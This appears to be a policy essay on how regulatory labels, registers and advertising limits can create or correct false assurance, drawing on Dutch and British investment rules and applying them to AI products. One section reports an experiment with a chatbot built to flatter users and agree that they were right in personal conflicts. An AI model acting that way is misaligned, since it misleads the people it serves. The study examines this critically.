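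The Netherlands has used such a label for investments since 1 January 2012. Mondaq's *AFM publishes rules on the mandatory exemption notice* gives its English wording, which begins, "Attention! This investment falls outside AFM supervision." The notice then says that the activity needs no licence or no prospectus, and shows a drawing of a person thinking beside a question mark. A Dutch government answer in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, says the notice should make investors aware that nobody has reviewed a prospectus or issued a licence.

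This notice is the clearest example of marking the unchecked part of a market. Its stated aim is to raise awareness, but evidence that it does so is lacking. The wording may also be too abstract. A study published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, advises that investment warnings should be striking, describe concrete consequences and appear at several stages of the decision. Replacing "No prospectus required", which describes a legal category, with "No regulator has read this company's claims" would tell investors what is missing.

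The notice also works only if sellers display it, and dishonest sellers have the most reason to leave it out. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 offers are supervised and 6 of these are fraudulent. Of the other 400, 40 are fraudulent, and 20 of those illegally omit the notice. There are then 620 offers without a notice, of which 26, or about 4 per cent, are fraudulent. An investor who takes a missing notice as proof of supervision would expect 1 per cent, the rate among supervised offers. Inspectors have to look for missing notices, or the system will create its own implied truth effect.

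A "not checked" label on AI products would face the same problem. People might also stop noticing the label, because most AI products have not had a government test and would carry it. It would be more useful where shoppers see checked and unchecked products together, such as in an app store that sells approved medical software beside general health chatbots. The store could add the label itself, without relying on each developer.

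### Grades and live registers

A grade gives more information than a pass mark, but if grades are voluntary, companies with low grades can leave them off. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that people preferred a device with no label to one whose label showed bad security and privacy, because they did not expect the unlabelled device to be as bad. It therefore recommends moving towards compulsory labels.

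Compulsory grades for AI would first need an agreed scale. A homework app might be secure, inaccurate and careful with children's data. A parent who cared about one of those properties couldn't judge it from a single combined grade. Separate grades would avoid this but take longer to read.

A layered label puts the most important facts on the product and the rest behind a link or QR code. Few people scanned the codes in the device-label research, and in the loan experiment people understood information less well when it was behind a click. The label on the product should therefore include the limits that customers are most likely to get wrong, even if the linked page contains everything.

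Unlike a printed label, a live register can keep up with software updates. An article in Communications of the ACM recommends a central register that computers can read. Shops could then copy the information onto their product pages, and comparison apps could recommend devices that match a buyer's preferences. Other programs could check a maker's declarations against how the device behaves, such as whether it encrypts its traffic.

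A register of AI tests could automatically show when a product had moved from a tested version to an untested one. It would have to list versions, products and risks as well as companies. Otherwise it could mislead people, as the FCA's register misled some of London Capital & Finance's customers. Someone would also have to be legally required to keep the register current, because an out-of-date entry on an official website could reassure people more than no entry.

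### Warnings on a chatbot that flatters its users

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment that tested warnings on a chatbot. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat each user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

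One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations:

| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Trust in its performance | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is AI, not human | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
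| It is AI and may agree with you when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning about harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two explicit warnings slightly reduced trust, made the chatbot seem less objective, and made people less inclined to use it again. None of the effects in the last two columns was statistically significant. Simply identifying the chatbot as AI, which recent bills have focused on, made no detectable difference to anything measured.

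Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence, and may therefore offer "a false sense of protection". But their results are inconclusive on whether explicit warnings reduce people's belief that they were in the right. The confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 or 0.20 standard deviations, which are larger than the measured effects on trust and exceed 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

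The evidence on willingness to repair the conflict is firmer. The longest warning probably increased that willingness by less than 0.09, if at all. The warnings also did not make users feel less understood or cared for, and that feeling may be how flattery works on people who know it is flattery.

The experiment did not measure whether the warnings made anyone feel protected. The banners described how the chatbot behaved, not whether anyone had checked it, so the results apply to scope statements only by analogy. They suggest that a test of the homework app's five lines should measure what people do as well as what they believe, because a parent may learn that nobody tested the app with children and still leave a child alone with it.

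### Limits on advertising regulated status

A regulator can also restrict claims that create false assurance. Under the U.S. Code, registered investment advisers may not "represent or imply in any manner whatsoever" that the government has sponsored, recommended or approved them, or has judged their abilities. They may say they are registered if this is true and they do not misrepresent what registration means.

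The second condition matters most for false assurance because it covers true statements that leave a false impression. British rules already worked in a similar way when the FCA censured London Capital & Finance for exaggerating the importance of its authorisation. The weakness in that case was enforcement, since the censure came almost five years after the firm collapsed.

Since 2020, British regulators have done more to control who can advertise and to whom. The FCA banned the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors in January 2020 and made the ban permanent a year later. Since February 2024, authorised firms have generally needed specific permission to approve advertisements for unauthorised firms. The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, makes firms responsible for helping customers make informed decisions.

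The mini-bond ban is the most direct of these measures. It would have prevented most of London Capital & Finance's marketing, however the firm described its authorisation. It does not stop an authorised firm from mentioning its authorisation while selling other unregulated products.

A rule for AI could follow the American law on advisers and let a company say that a government institute had tested its model, provided this was true and the company did not misrepresent what the test meant. CallSphere, the seller of voice agents that advertises its suppliers' CAISI agreements, would then have to consider whether customers took the advertising to mean that the government had tested its agents. The rule would be fairly easy to follow, but it would not help people who assume, without any prompting from the seller, that a product was tested.

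### Three objections to relying on disclosure

Disclosure shifts work onto users. *Disclosure* (2019), a report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators, ASIC and AFM, argues that disclosure should not be the default way to protect consumers. Financial decisions are complex, some firms deliberately make them more so, and simplifying a document does not simplify the decision. ASIC (2019) says that case studies from four countries found that compulsory disclosures and warnings often failed and sometimes backfired.

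A correction also does little if few customers notice and believe it. Suppose half of a product's customers wrongly believe that a regulator approved it. If a fifth of those customers notice a correction, and half of those who notice it believe it, 45 per cent of all customers will still be mistaken.

Even people who notice a warning rarely change their plans. In a 2016 AFM survey quoted by VEB, the Dutch investors' association, 59 per cent of people who invest without an adviser said they noted warnings and invested anyway. Another 34 per cent looked for more information but still invested, and 5 per cent did not invest. This suggests that warnings are a weak way to keep people out of unsuitable investments. It does not show that the warnings failed to inform people, because some of those who invested may have understood the risk and accepted it.

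Public confidence in a warning is also weak evidence that it works. AFM's *Caution borrowing money* found that Dutch consumers had confidence in a compulsory warning on credit advertisements, while experts on communication and behaviour doubted its effect.

Disclosure may also reduce trust in real protection, which is a problem only if trust falls below what the protection deserves. A reader could take "no regulator has approved this" to mean that the seller has no legal duties, or "not checked" to mean "dangerous". A good scope statement should therefore include what somebody checked as well as what nobody did. Similarly, explaining the protections in the bitcoin experiment avoided a loss of trust in the FCA.

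Finally, firms can use a disclosure as a legal defence. A company that has printed the required sentence may argue that it warned customers, even if it knows they misunderstood. *Disclosure as being necessary but not sufficient*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, reports that the Australian and Dutch regulators told firms not to "hide behind technical compliance". A regulator can weaken this defence by judging the impression the whole advertisement gives. It can also ask the company for evidence that customers understood the sentence, instead of proof that it was printed.

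### When to disclose, ban a claim or regulate more

These measures can work together, but each suits a different cause of false assurance:

| Measure | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers need a particular fact and can act on it | Many people will not read or believe it |
| Ban on misleading claims | A seller's words create the mistake | Leaves assumptions that no seller prompted |
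| Wider regulation | The harm is serious and many people will stay mistaken | Costs more, and needs a check that works |

Disclosure is useful to professional buyers because they can act on it. A hospital choosing an AI system can read a scope statement, ask for tests of the current version and buy something else if the results are poor. A job applicant can do none of this, because the employer chooses the software. Telling the applicant that nobody checked it would correct a false belief but offer little protection, so it is better to require a check.

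A ban on misleading claims is usually the first thing to try when advertising causes false assurance, because it does little harm to honest companies. It would suit the case of a toy maker that mentions children's privacy law to suggest that somebody has tested its chatbot, but not the case of food supplements, which many shoppers assume are approved because of how they look and where they are sold.

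With wider regulation, more of what people assume has been checked really has been, and no one has to read anything, but the cost can be high. Cox and de Goeij discuss abolishing exemptions so that regulators would review every investment offer, and warn that the expense could keep some companies from raising money at all.

Whether disclosure or regulation is better can depend on the size of the possible harm. Suppose that 10,000 people would each lose £100 on a product they wrongly think is approved, for a total of £1 million. A notice that costs £20,000 and prevents 10 per cent of the loss saves £80,000 overall. A required check that costs £700,000 and prevents 60 per cent leaves society £100,000 worse off. If each person stood to lose £1,000, the notice would save £980,000 and the check £5.3 million.

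Dutch policy on small investment offers shows how the choice can become harder over time. Companies could at first raise less than €2.5 million a year without an approved prospectus. The limit later rose to €5 million, and the AFM expected European law to raise it to €12 million. The AFM's *Risico's op crimineel gedrag bij vrijgestelde aanbiedingen* supports making it easier for smaller businesses to raise money, but finds a considerable risk of crime in exempt offers, which the AFM expects to grow. As the exemption widens, more money depends on investors understanding the notice.

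The AFM's response combines disclosure with supervision. It wants to use data to look for problems more actively. According to RegAlert, it says this requires companies to keep notifying it of exempt offers and giving investors an information document. The notification is useful even if no investor reads the document, because it tells the AFM which offers exist.

AI regulators could copy this arrangement. They could require a company selling a chatbot for children to notify them, publish a scope statement and report serious failures, without requiring approval before sale. They could then require tests for products that proved dangerous. This would be cheaper than testing everything, and it would not depend on unreliable tests to decide which products to allow. But parents might hear that the chatbot was "registered with the government" and assume it had passed a test, so the company would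 need to follow the same advertising limits as American investment advisers.
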